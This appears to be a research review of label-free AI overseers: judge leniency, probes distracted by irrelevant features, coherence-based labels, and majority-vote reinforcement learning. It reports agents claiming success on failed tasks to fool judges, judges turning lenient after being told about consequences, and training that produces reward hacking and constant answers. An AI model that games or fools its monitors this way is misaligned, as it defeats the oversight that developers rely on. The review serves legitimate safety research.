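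Any two passes agreed on 97.9% to 98.6% of the examples. But each pass flagged only about 3% of them as noncompliant, and two judges that flagged 3% at random would agree on 94%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts, was 0.677. The flags were much less stable than the overall agreement, and 52% to 60% of the examples flagged in any one pass went unflagged in at least one other. Only 1.28% of the dataset was flagged in all five passes.

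Almost all of the disagreement here comes from the flags, so a developer who scored overseers by raw agreement would prefer one that never flagged anything, as in the worked example of 1,000 actions.

Glass labelled 450 examples without seeing the judge's votes, and a second annotator who relabelled 150 of them agreed on 96.7%. When only one of the judge's five passes had flagged an example, the human label was "noncompliant" 55.3% of the time. With two flags out of five, it was about 60%. A majority vote would clear all of these examples, so it was too lenient on these split votes. The two noncompliance rates each rest on only about 38 examples, but they suggest that a lone flag can be right more often than the four votes against it.

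Glass and Miron report that the judge's unanimous labels found 97.0% of the noncompliant examples. This figure leaves out the split votes and counts 130 correctly flagged examples against four missed ones (130/134 = 97.0%). It also depends on how they chose their sample of 450. They drew 150 examples each from those that all five passes had cleared, those that all five had flagged, and those with split votes. As a result, 241 of the 450 were noncompliant, a far larger share than in the full dataset.

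The four misses matter more than they seem to because they came from the group that makes up 94.75% of the dataset. If the same rate, 4 in 150, holds across that group, the judge missed over twice as many violations as it unanimously flagged, and its recall is only 30.4%. Glass and Miron also calculate this figure but consider four examples too few to draw conclusions from. An exact 95% interval for 4 in 150 runs from about 0.7% to 6.7%, which would put recall between roughly 15% and 60%, still far below 97%. When violations are rare, measuring false acceptances requires labelling many of the examples the judge accepted.

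### Which way current judges err

The clearest evidence that judges lean towards acceptance comes from work on computer-use agents, which operate websites, phones and desktop programs. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, collected 1,019 records of these agents at work. Three people labelled each record as a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agent had failed in 57% of the records. Sun and colleagues then asked 27 models that can read both text and screenshots whether the agent had completed its task.

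Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one overall, and about two to one for the strongest judges. The records contained more failed runs than successful ones, but this accounts for only a little of the imbalance. If judges had been equally likely to misjudge either kind of run, the ratio would have been 1.3 to one. The average judge was therefore about 2.3 times as likely to accept a failed run as to reject a successful one.

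The last column in the table below comes from a harder subset of 284 records. Sun and colleagues drew most of them from cases where the annotators initially disagreed, and deliberately included more failures.

| Judge | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | Discrimination | Failed runs accepted (hard subset) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 80 points | 30.3% |
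| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% | 2.5% | 78 points | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 3.2% | 66 points | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 0.2% | 46 points | 98.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 19.1% | 68 points | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.8% | 27.0% | 65 points | 22.7% |

On the hard subset, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted almost every run, including 98.5% of the failures and 98.8% of the successes. Its verdicts would look very stable under a consistency check. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 erred toward rejecting runs, and GPT-5.2 rejected 70% of the successful runs on the hard subset. On the full set, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were nearly equal at telling successes from failures, although one accepted four times as many failed runs as the other. Much of the difference between them is in their thresholds for accepting a run.

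Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency to the judges' reliance on the agent's own account of its work. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions from the record changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Changing which screenshots the judge received changed only 5% to 7%, no more than the 6% to 9% that changed when the same judge evaluated the same record again with random sampling. If a failed run ends with a confident claim of success, the judge often accepts it. A consistency check that repeats the judgement or changes the screenshots leaves that claim in the record, so the judge can easily accept the failed run each time.

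Text-only judges also lean toward acceptance on other tasks. *SLMJury* (2026) examined small models that grade answers to reasoning questions. When the best three made errors, they accepted a wrong answer 60% to 65% of the time. Their wrong rejections were mostly in mathematics and general reasoning, where they sometimes rejected correct solutions that used unusual notation.

On *MCJudgeBench*, judges labelled partly satisfied constraints "yes" more often than "partial". This error barely affects accuracy, because only 33 of the 653 constraints are partly satisfied. Another 65 are violated, so a judge that always answered "yes" would score 85.0%. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 85.8%. GPT-5.2 without reasoning scored 77.5%, or about 147 errors. At most 98 of these can involve partly satisfied or violated constraints, so it must have marked down at least 49 constraints that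 were fully satisfied. GPT-5.2 was therefore fairly strict on this benchmark as well.

### How far the lean generalises

Context can make a judge more lenient. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight judges to label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. In some runs, they added a sentence saying that the model that wrote the responses would be retrained if it scored low, permanently removed if it scored low, or deployed to millions of users if it scored high.

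The largest change on the two safety benchmarks came from a version of DeepSeek-R1 judging subtly harmful responses. It flagged 33.1% of them without an added sentence about consequences and 23.3% after reading that high scores would lead to deployment, even though one might expect this to make a judge more careful. A keyword search of the model's reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any judgement, so a developer monitoring the reasoning would have seen nothing unusual.

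The typical effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report that the share of responses flagged as unsafe fell by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the added sentence. The detailed results in their appendix average to smaller drops, between 0.3 and 2.6 points. Across the 72 combinations of judge, sentence, benchmark and response type on the two safety benchmarks, the judges became more lenient in 46, stricter in 16 and did not change in ten. Some of the added leniency was an improvement, because the judges had wrongly flagged about a tenth of the clearly safe responses on one benchmark.

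The same judges were far too strict on refusals to answer ordinary questions. Gupta and colleagues count a polite refusal as safe because it contains nothing harmful. On one benchmark, the judges flagged at most 1.3% of refusals of harmful requests. But when the refused requests were ordinary questions from MT-Bench, a test of general quality, Qwen2.5-72B flagged 77% of the refusals as unsafe and DeepSeek-V3 flagged 55%, which may be because the refusals were unhelpful. Either way, how lenient a judge is on one kind of response does not predict how lenient it is on another.

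Experiments with misleading hints also give mixed results. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gave judges of agents' work a cue that the agent had done well or badly, and counted how often the cue turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. On four of five datasets, cues led judges to reject good work more often than to approve bad work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, the rates were 28% and 5%. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, where most of the work passes and the corresponding rates were 21% and 36%.

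*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) gave a judge of video question answering a few worked examples before each verdict. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than the human consensus did. An equally strong skew towards rejection left its acceptance rate in line with the consensus, though a more extreme skew might have had an effect. The judge agreed only weakly with humans in every condition, but the result still suggests that an overseer that uses its own past verdicts as examples could become more lenient, even before any training, if most of those verdicts are acceptances.

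Many current judges therefore lean towards acceptance, but not all do. The evidence is strongest when a judge decides whether somebody has finished a task or met a requirement, and when the work looks complete. It is weaker for safety verdicts, and some recent models lean towards rejection. To learn which way an overseer errs, a developer has to measure its false acceptances and false rejections separately, on labelled items of the kind it will judge.

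## Experiments with probes and labels found by coherence

Researchers have also built overseers without labels, then compared the overseers' verdicts with correct labels that had been held back. They report either accuracy or how well the overseer ranks good items above bad ones. Neither figure gives the false acceptance rate, so these experiments show whether an overseer can still tell good from bad, but they give only indirect evidence of whether it has become lenient.

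### Early results with probes

Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe to give confident and opposite answers to a statement and its negation. They used ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. On average across five language models, the probes answered 71.2% of the questions correctly. Asking the models directly without examples (zero-shot prompting) gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after balancing the answers. Probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7%.

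The CCS probes also seemed robust to misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the zero-shot accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of probes on its activations rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This evidence comes from a single model because most of the others were robust to the false answers.

Farquhar and colleagues then took prompts that asked about the sentiment of a film review and added the word "Banana" to a random half and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy at classifying sentiment fell to 50%. Many CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word, while others, which differed only in their random starting weights, did not. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's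 sentiment.

In another test, the prompt gave worked examples of Alice classifying texts by topic, but not her opinion on the text in question. Her classifications were correct except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. Simpler label-free methods were less affected. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not track anybody's beliefs. In the film-review test, for example, a probe could predict Alice's opinion just by checking whether two words in the prompt matched.

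Laurito and colleagues could not replicate the company result on three other models. Their remedy, which subtracts the mean within groups of similar pairs, raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% when the prompts contained random words. But Canavan and colleagues found that the same remedy made no appreciable difference when the distraction was a professor's opinion about a mathematics problem.

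An agent's confident claim of success would be a similar distraction for an overseer of agents. Such claims often misled the computer-use judges in the previous section. A label-free probe that learned to detect them would accept every failed run that included one, and the CCS loss would not reveal the problem.

### How internal coherence maximization searches for labels

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method of Wen and colleagues, looks for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search adds one label at a time:

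1. Choose eight items, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another item. The search favours unlabelled items that have a logical relation to a labelled one, such as a second answer to the same question. It can also return to a labelled item, which lets it correct early mistakes.
3. Show the model the other labelled items as examples, and give the new item whichever label the model considers more probable.
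4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the permitted combinations for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the new set of labels if its score is higher than before. If the score has fallen by an amount d, keep the new set with probability e^(−d/T).

The temperature T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. The search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 at the first step, but only a 6% chance at the hundredth. Accepting some such changes early helps the search leave a set of labels that no single change would improve. In a test with 128 items, the search needed two to four steps per item on average. The model then learns from the finished labels, either through fine-tuning or from examples in its prompt.

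### How well the resulting overseers performed

In most of Wen and colleagues' tasks, the model acts as an overseer, judging answers that somebody else has written. It decides whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct (GSM8K), whether an answer is true or repeats a common misconception (TruthfulQA), and which of two responses is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models fine-tuned on different labels, with CCS probes for comparison.

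| Task | ICM labels | Human-provided labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd labels) | 65.2% | 53.0% |

ICM came within about one point of correct labels on the first two tasks. On Alpaca, where correctness was judged by a majority vote among four people, ICM did better than labels from one crowd worker per item. On the blog-post task from the first section, ICM did about as well as correct labels.

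Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a working assistant. They collected 5,000 pairs of responses and had a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet label statements of the form "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". Many of the responses were too long to fit into one prompt as examples, so they changed the search to split the data into parts, fine-tune the model on all but one, and use it to relabel the one left out. Where two labels contradicted each other, they kept the more confident one.

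Fine-tuning on the finished labels produced a reward model, an overseer that scores another model's responses during training. An assistant learned from those scores over 250,000 episodes of mathematics, coding and instruction-following. A second assistant went through the same training with a reward model based on production-grade human labels.

A separate reward model, built on Claude 4 Opus, gave the two assistants about the same average score. The label-free assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. It also learned faster, including 2.5 times as fast on chat. This is the best evidence so far that a label-free overseer can replace human labels in practice, because the model was commercial and the training run was realistic. The main weakness is that another model did the scoring, so people might not rate the two assistants equally.

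The reward models were less evenly matched. On a standard benchmark, the model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the label-free one. The human-label model was right 66% of the time on two difficult subsets where most of the others were close to chance. A model trained on only 512 human labels did worse than the label-free model trained on 5,000 unlabelled pairs.

The assistant experiment compares pairs, which rules out a constant verdict, so it is weak evidence about how lenient an overseer would be if it approved single actions.

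Wen and colleagues designed one test so that ICM would fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. An overseer might fail in the same way on a company's internal rules. If a rule forbids an action that the model would otherwise classify as harmless, the most coherent labels would probably mark the action as safe, and the overseer would learn to accept it.

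### Why the labels worked, and where they stopped working

ICM's labels are more useful than their accuracy suggests. Wen and colleagues compared them with labels that had the same number of errors in random places, and the model always learned more from ICM's. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) repeated this comparison on data about people's opinions and preferences. On two opinion surveys, ICM's labels led to accuracy about eight points higher than equally accurate labels that were less coherent. But errors may also be easier to learn when they follow a pattern, so an overseer could pick up a consistent habit of excusing one kind of harm more readily than scattered mistakes.

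Simpler methods achieve much of the same result. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) put examples with random labels into the prompt, which alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correctly labelled examples, depending on the dataset. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from showing the model what kind of task it faces. A method that reuses the model's predictions as examples and removes contradictions closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

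In each round, this method selects equal numbers of "true" and "false" predictions as examples. That makes a drift towards one label less likely, but it assumes that about half of the items are good. With 20 harmful actions among 1,000, a balanced prompt of 128 examples would need 64 labeled "harmful", and at least 44 of those would be mislabeled harmless actions.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that ICM's result on TruthfulQA depended partly on correct labels. The consistency rule for that dataset forced two answers to the same question to share a label if both were right or both were wrong. For example, the rule gave the same label to four answers that name London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, respectively, as the biggest European city that does not host a national government. Since these answers contradict each other, a model can work out that all four are false without identifying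 the right city. The rules for GSM8K and Alpaca do not leak labels in this way.

When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. On the blog posts, accuracy peaked at about 65% and drifted down to 60%. They had confirmed their settings with Wen and colleagues, and other researchers told them of similar problems. A developer without ground-truth labels could not have seen either peak, so would not have known when to stop the search.

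With about 30,000 training items instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved accuracy by about ten points, but the simple label-free methods mostly did not improve. Some collapsed to between 50% and 55% accuracy within two passes through the data. Generating all the labels once, instead of regenerating them as the model changed, prevented the collapse. This fits the theory of self-training, in which repeated relabelling amplifies a model's errors. A constant verdict would also score about 50% on balanced data, but so would random verdicts. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this scale.

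Even ICM's good results don't determine the false acceptance rate. The GSM8K test set has one right and one wrong solution for each question, according to Shrivastava and colleagues. On such a set, 77.0% accuracy means a discrimination of 54 points, compared with 56 for correct labels. With that accuracy, the overseer could accept anywhere from none of the wrong solutions to 46% of them.

### Distracting features in more realistic data

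Canavan and colleagues tested label-free methods under harder conditions. Some prompt the model, either directly or with its own earlier predictions as examples. Others train probes, using CCS or principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the "yes" and "no" versions of a question differ most. They replaced ICM with the less compute-intensive prompting method from the previous section of experiments. For comparison, they trained a probe on correct labels for an easy task, comparing two numbers, and applied it to the harder tasks.

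In the first tests, the model had to choose which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. When the prompt said that a professor agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by over ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most results by less than five points, and a different tense by less than two. The methods therefore seem most vulnerable to features that the model treats as important.

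Asking for the right property often did not prevent the methods from detecting a different one. On comments from news sites, most methods identified toxic comments about as well as sexually explicit ones, or better, even when the prompt asked only about explicitness. On political statements, the verdicts mostly followed the speaker's political leaning, including those of the probe trained on the easy labelled task.

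Mixing mathematics solutions with claims about political values produced two further errors. CCS learned to tell mathematics from politics, a consistent distinction that is unrelated to correctness. The prompting method that reuses its own predictions ended up labelling all politically liberal answers as correct. Self-training had strengthened a political bias until it applied to every such answer, but this was not a bias towards accepting answers in general.

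### What AUROC measures

Canavan and colleagues report most of their remaining results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. An overseer usually scores each action by how harmful it looks and rejects the action if the score passes a threshold. The curve plots the share of harmful actions the overseer catches against the share of harmless ones it wrongly rejects, at every threshold. The area under the curve equals the probability that a random harmful action scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, a constant score gives 0.5 and a completely reversed ranking gives 0.

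Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* that AUROC does not require a fixed threshold. For the same reason, it does not measure leniency. Raising every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged, but could turn an overseer that accepts everything into one that rejects everything. A low AUROC therefore shows that the overseer has lost the ability to discriminate, but does not show that it accepts more.

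A low AUROC limits the choices of whoever sets the threshold. The table shows the share of harmful actions that an overseer accepts at three thresholds, assuming the scores of harmless and harmful actions are normally distributed with the same spread.

| Harmless actions rejected | Harmful accepted, AUROC 0.67 | Harmful accepted, AUROC 0.75 | Harmful accepted, AUROC 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 77% |
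| 5% | 85% | 76% | 52% |
| 50% | 27% | 17% | 6% |

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 actions are harmful and that the developer tolerates 49 false alarms, or 5% of the harmless actions. An overseer with an AUROC of 0.75 would catch about five of the harmful actions, and one with 0.87 would catch about ten. Setting the threshold to keep false alarms rare therefore makes a weak overseer lenient, even if training did not push it toward leniency.

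### Training sets with almost no bad examples

Canavan and colleagues trained overseers on sequences of bash commands, of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe and the rest malicious. The overseers then ranked the sequences in a separate test set. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 with either Llama 3.1 8B or 70B. The imbalance could not affect the probe that was trained on labelled number comparisons instead of bash commands. That probe reached 0.87 with the 70B model but only 0.67 with the 8B model.

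Imbalance explains only part of the poor results. In a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues note that the methods already did poorly when half of the commands were safe, because of distracting features such as answer length. Making the set unbalanced often lowered the scores further. With the smaller model, for instance, CCS reached 0.75 on the balanced set. The figures for label-free probes are also somewhat inflated, because Canavan and colleagues used the test labels to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "safe", so a reversed ranking still scored well.

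The mathematics problems showed the effect of imbalance more clearly, because the methods worked well on the balanced version. Compared with training on a balanced set, CCS and PCA probes did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct, and about as well or better when every solution was incorrect.

The second result is surprising because truth is the same for every training item in both cases, so subtracting the mean should remove it. Perhaps the model represents degrees of correctness. Wrong solutions may range from slightly off to absurd, which would leave some variation for the probe to find, while correct solutions may look more alike. Canavan and colleagues do not test this explanation.

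Whatever its cause, the asymmetry is inconvenient for safety work, where most available examples are good. Probes trained on mostly good data ranked examples less accurately. The experiments did not measure whether these probes also accepted more examples.

Imbalance is much less of an obstacle when the labels are known. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam using between one and ten spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones. On average, the best probes had an AUROC 0.045 higher than when trained on equal numbers of each, and they caught 9.3 percentage points more spam at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary emails. On a dishonesty benchmark, adding honest examples raised AUROC by 0.055. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the larger training set made the probes catch slightly less of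 the spam in text messages, which they had not been trained on. Still, a few confirmed incidents may be enough to make a large collection of harmless actions useful for training a probe.

Consistency is a poor substitute for correctness labels when training probes. One measure of consistency is semantic entropy, which is how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. *The Confidence Manifold*, a 2026 paper on how models represent correctness, reports that probes trained on semantic entropy failed to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, while probes trained on correctness labels succeeded.

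### Labels from easier tasks, and attempts to combine methods

Given the score of 0.87, one possible remedy when nobody can label the hard task is to label an easy one and hope that the overseer's representation of correctness carries over. The easy labels are an external anchor only for the easy task, so the remedy depends on how far a probe generalises.

Results from other probes are mixed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". The probes also worked on other statements that a model can check by recalling facts, but failed when the model had to count or do arithmetic in several steps. Performance also depended on the layer. In some early layers, the probe was almost perfect on plain statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning it almost always scored false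 negated statements as more likely to be true than true ones.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on one ordinary kind of truth worked well on other ordinary kinds but missed sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. This gap matters for oversight. A probe trained on all kinds together worked well on each, but training it requires labelled examples of every kind.

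Fine-tuning whole models has similar limits. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked benchmark questions by how thousands of models had done on them and split each benchmark into ten difficulty levels. Models trained on one level improved most on neighbouring levels, and on distant levels they sometimes did worse than before training. These models answered questions rather than judging other systems, but an overseer trained only on obvious violations could plausibly have the same trouble with subtle ones.

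Canavan and colleagues combined easy labels with unlabelled examples of the hard task to try to get more from the labels. In one version, they trained a probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss and the ordinary loss on the number comparisons. They hoped the unlabelled examples would show which features matter in the hard task, and the labelled ones would rule out features unrelated to truth.

They also built ensembles of 128 or 256 probes, some with random directions and some from PCA. In one design, they added each new probe unchanged if it agreed with the existing ensemble on more than half of the training items, and reversed its verdicts otherwise. This keeps the probes from cancelling each other out, but a majority that follows the wrong feature will still determine the result. In the other design, they gave more weight to probes that did better on the number comparisons. A probe with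 an AUROC of 0.9 on that task had about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5.

Both remedies helped in some tests but not reliably. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only method whose verdicts on the political statements followed factual correctness more than political leaning, but they did not have the same success on the news comments. When most of the commands were safe, no combination of label-free training and easy labels exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, although the probe trained only on the easy labels, which came from number comparisons, had reached 0.87 with the larger model.

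Canavan and colleagues also suggest a remedy they did not try: using a weak classifier to roughly label the training set, then resampling it to balance the two classes. This would work only if the classifier identified enough of the bad items. A classifier with a permissive default would label most of them "safe", and the label-free method would then train on a set that only looked balanced.

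## Experiments that reward majority answers

The models in these experiments answer questions, mostly in mathematics and science. They do not judge another system's work, so the experiments do not measure false acceptance rates. The results matter for overseers because training rewards only agreement, often for hundreds of steps, while the researchers withhold the correct answers and use them to track what the model learns.

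### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions of a test without showing it the answers. For each question, the method works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 solutions.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and uses the most common one as the pseudo-label.
3. The program keeps 32 of the solutions for training and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label, and 0 otherwise.
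4. Training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. The next round uses new samples and a new vote.

The table shows accuracy before and after training on four tests. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a mixed set of mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
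| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

These gains are larger than the convergence theorem would imply. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had only converged to its original majority answer on each question, it would have scored 66.4% on MATH-500, the accuracy of its original majority vote. It scored 83.4%, so training on some questions must have helped with others.

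Zuo and colleagues attribute part of the success to what they call a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was initially right for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were right. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and the 64 samples contain "15" eleven times, "12" four times and 49 other answers that rarely repeat. Since 15 wins the vote, eleven samples wrongly get a reward of 1 and four wrongly get 0. The other 49 correctly get 0, so 77% of the rewards are right even though the label is wrong.

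Some of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the average response of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 2,339 tokens to 624, and most models in the study had a limit of 3,072. A model that learns to finish and to state its answer in the expected format will score higher without getting better at mathematics. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* also points out that Qwen models improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness. The method helped less where the model was weaker, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 45 points on the easiest problems but only 17 on the hardest.

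### What happens in longer runs

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues proposed a similar method, which recomputes the majority answers as the model changes. They expected it to help as long as the majority answer was more accurate than a single sample. This advantage disappears once all the samples agree, because the majority answer is then the same as every sample. Later papers cite their work as evidence that prolonged training leads first to reward hacking, where a model earns more reward without doing the task better, and then to collapse.

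To test how general the problem is, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using either majority voting or one of four rewards for the model's confidence in its own text. Accuracy rose and then fell under all five rewards. It fell most slowly under majority voting and self-certainty, one of the confidence rewards. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. The two rewards for low entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

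The model rewarded for majority answers at first matched or beat one trained on correct answers. Later its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, so a developer who saw only the reward would have thought training was going well. The experiments varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

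The model's starting ability had more effect on when collapse happened. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and those that lasted longer tended to gain more from ordinary training on correct answers. He et al. therefore propose using the step at which a model collapses as a label-free measure of how well it will respond to training. But they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match the true ones, and finding that point requires the correct answers.

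In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared rewarding majority answers with rewarding true answers on AIME 2024. With majority rewards, the share of samples giving the most common answer rose much faster, but accuracy levelled off after about 125 steps. Qwen2.5-7B reached 22.1% accuracy with majority rewards and 62.7% with true answers. Zuo and colleagues had found almost no gap when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics-specialised model of the same size, on MATH-500. That model's accuracy before training was 46.7% on MATH-500, compared with 7.5% for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024.

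The result is worst when nearly all the majority answers start out wrong. When Wang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, almost none of the model's majority answers, which served as training labels, were correct. The share of samples giving the most common answer still rose to nearly 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

### A model that answered 0 to different questions

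*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a model collapsing to a constant answer. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward, improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

By step 846, the model was still working towards correct solutions but no longer reporting them. For a question about preparing a sucrose solution, it correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. Another question asked for the maximum speed of a wheel turned by a torque τ₀ against friction kω, where ω is the wheel's speed. The model derived the correct expression, τ₀/k, and again answered 0. Every sample for each question ended in 0, so all of them earned the full reward.

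*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how this happens. Because the network uses the same parameters for all questions, an answer that wins the majority vote on one question also gains votes on others. In the paper's model of training, this feedback continues until the network gives the same answer to every input.

An answer of 0 is a neutral default because it neither approves nor condemns anything, and the model would have earned the same reward by always answering 7. For an overseer, whether a constant 0 is lenient depends on the question. An overseer that always answers 0 accepts every solution if its task is to count errors, but rejects every solution if its task is to give a score from 0 to 10. The sucrose and wheel examples therefore show that majority rewards can produce a constant verdict, but not that the verdict would be "accept".

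These experiments also show that a model can keep an ability without using it in its answers. An overseer trained this way might correctly note that a command deletes a shared branch without permission, and then accept the command. Anyone comparing the reasoning with the verdict would notice the contradiction immediately, but the reward depends only on the verdict.

Rahman and colleagues call a response faithful if its reasoning supports its final answer. Models whose reasoning was less faithful did worse when rewards were noisy, scarce or label-free. With majority voting, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept its gains, and it did so on both mathematics and science questions.

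### Correct answers that lose their majority

The convergence theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems and found many where the majority answer changed from right to wrong. The table gives their results on MATH-500.

| Model | Problems that got worse | Problems newly learned | Overall accuracy |
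|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% → 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% → 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% → 89.1% |

Llama's overall accuracy rose by eight points even though it got worse at more than half of the problems, because its gains on the others were larger. Lin and colleagues then looked only at the problems that Llama ended up worse at or never solved. On these problems, the correct answer's share of the votes fell from about 58% at the start of training to almost zero by the last third.

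Across the three models on AIME 2025 and MATH-500, 21.6% of problems got worse and 0.7% were newly learned, a ratio of 31 to 1. This ratio makes training look more harmful than it was, because "newly learned" covers only problems the model could not solve at all before, whereas a problem can count as worse after a partial loss. Qwen3-4B gained 36 points on MATH-500 with almost no newly learned problems, so it must have improved mostly on problems it already solved some of the time.

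Lin and colleagues propose the flip rate as a warning sign that doesn't need labels. It is the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. The flip rate rises while answers are competing and falls once one dominates. In these runs, it fell before accuracy visibly dropped. On MATH-500, 41.1% of Llama's samples were correct while the flip rate was high, but only 3.3% were correct after it fell. The flip rate would also fall if correct answers were becoming dominant, so a drop alone doesn't show whether the model is learning or collapsing.

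Training could remove an overseer's correct rejections in the same way, as it did in the earlier example where it could change only one number for all actions.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Other experiments show that training on wrong majorities can be harmless or even useful. He et al. varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384 and trained for 600 steps each time. The model collapsed with 512 or more problems, but not with 32 or 128. They suggest that the model adjusts to a few problems through small, local changes, while a large set forces it to change its general behaviour. The KL divergence from the original model was about twice as large after training on 512 problems as after training on 32.

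He and colleagues then chose 32 problems on which the original majority was usually wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers were correct, yet the model had improved on AIME 2024 and AMC. This is consistent with the collapse that Wang, Wang and colleagues saw on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. In both cases, the model became more confident in its wrong answers to the training problems, and the improvement in the 32-problem experiment was on other problems. A small training set might therefore protect an overseer's general judgement, but it would not correct the overseer's verdicts on the items in that set.

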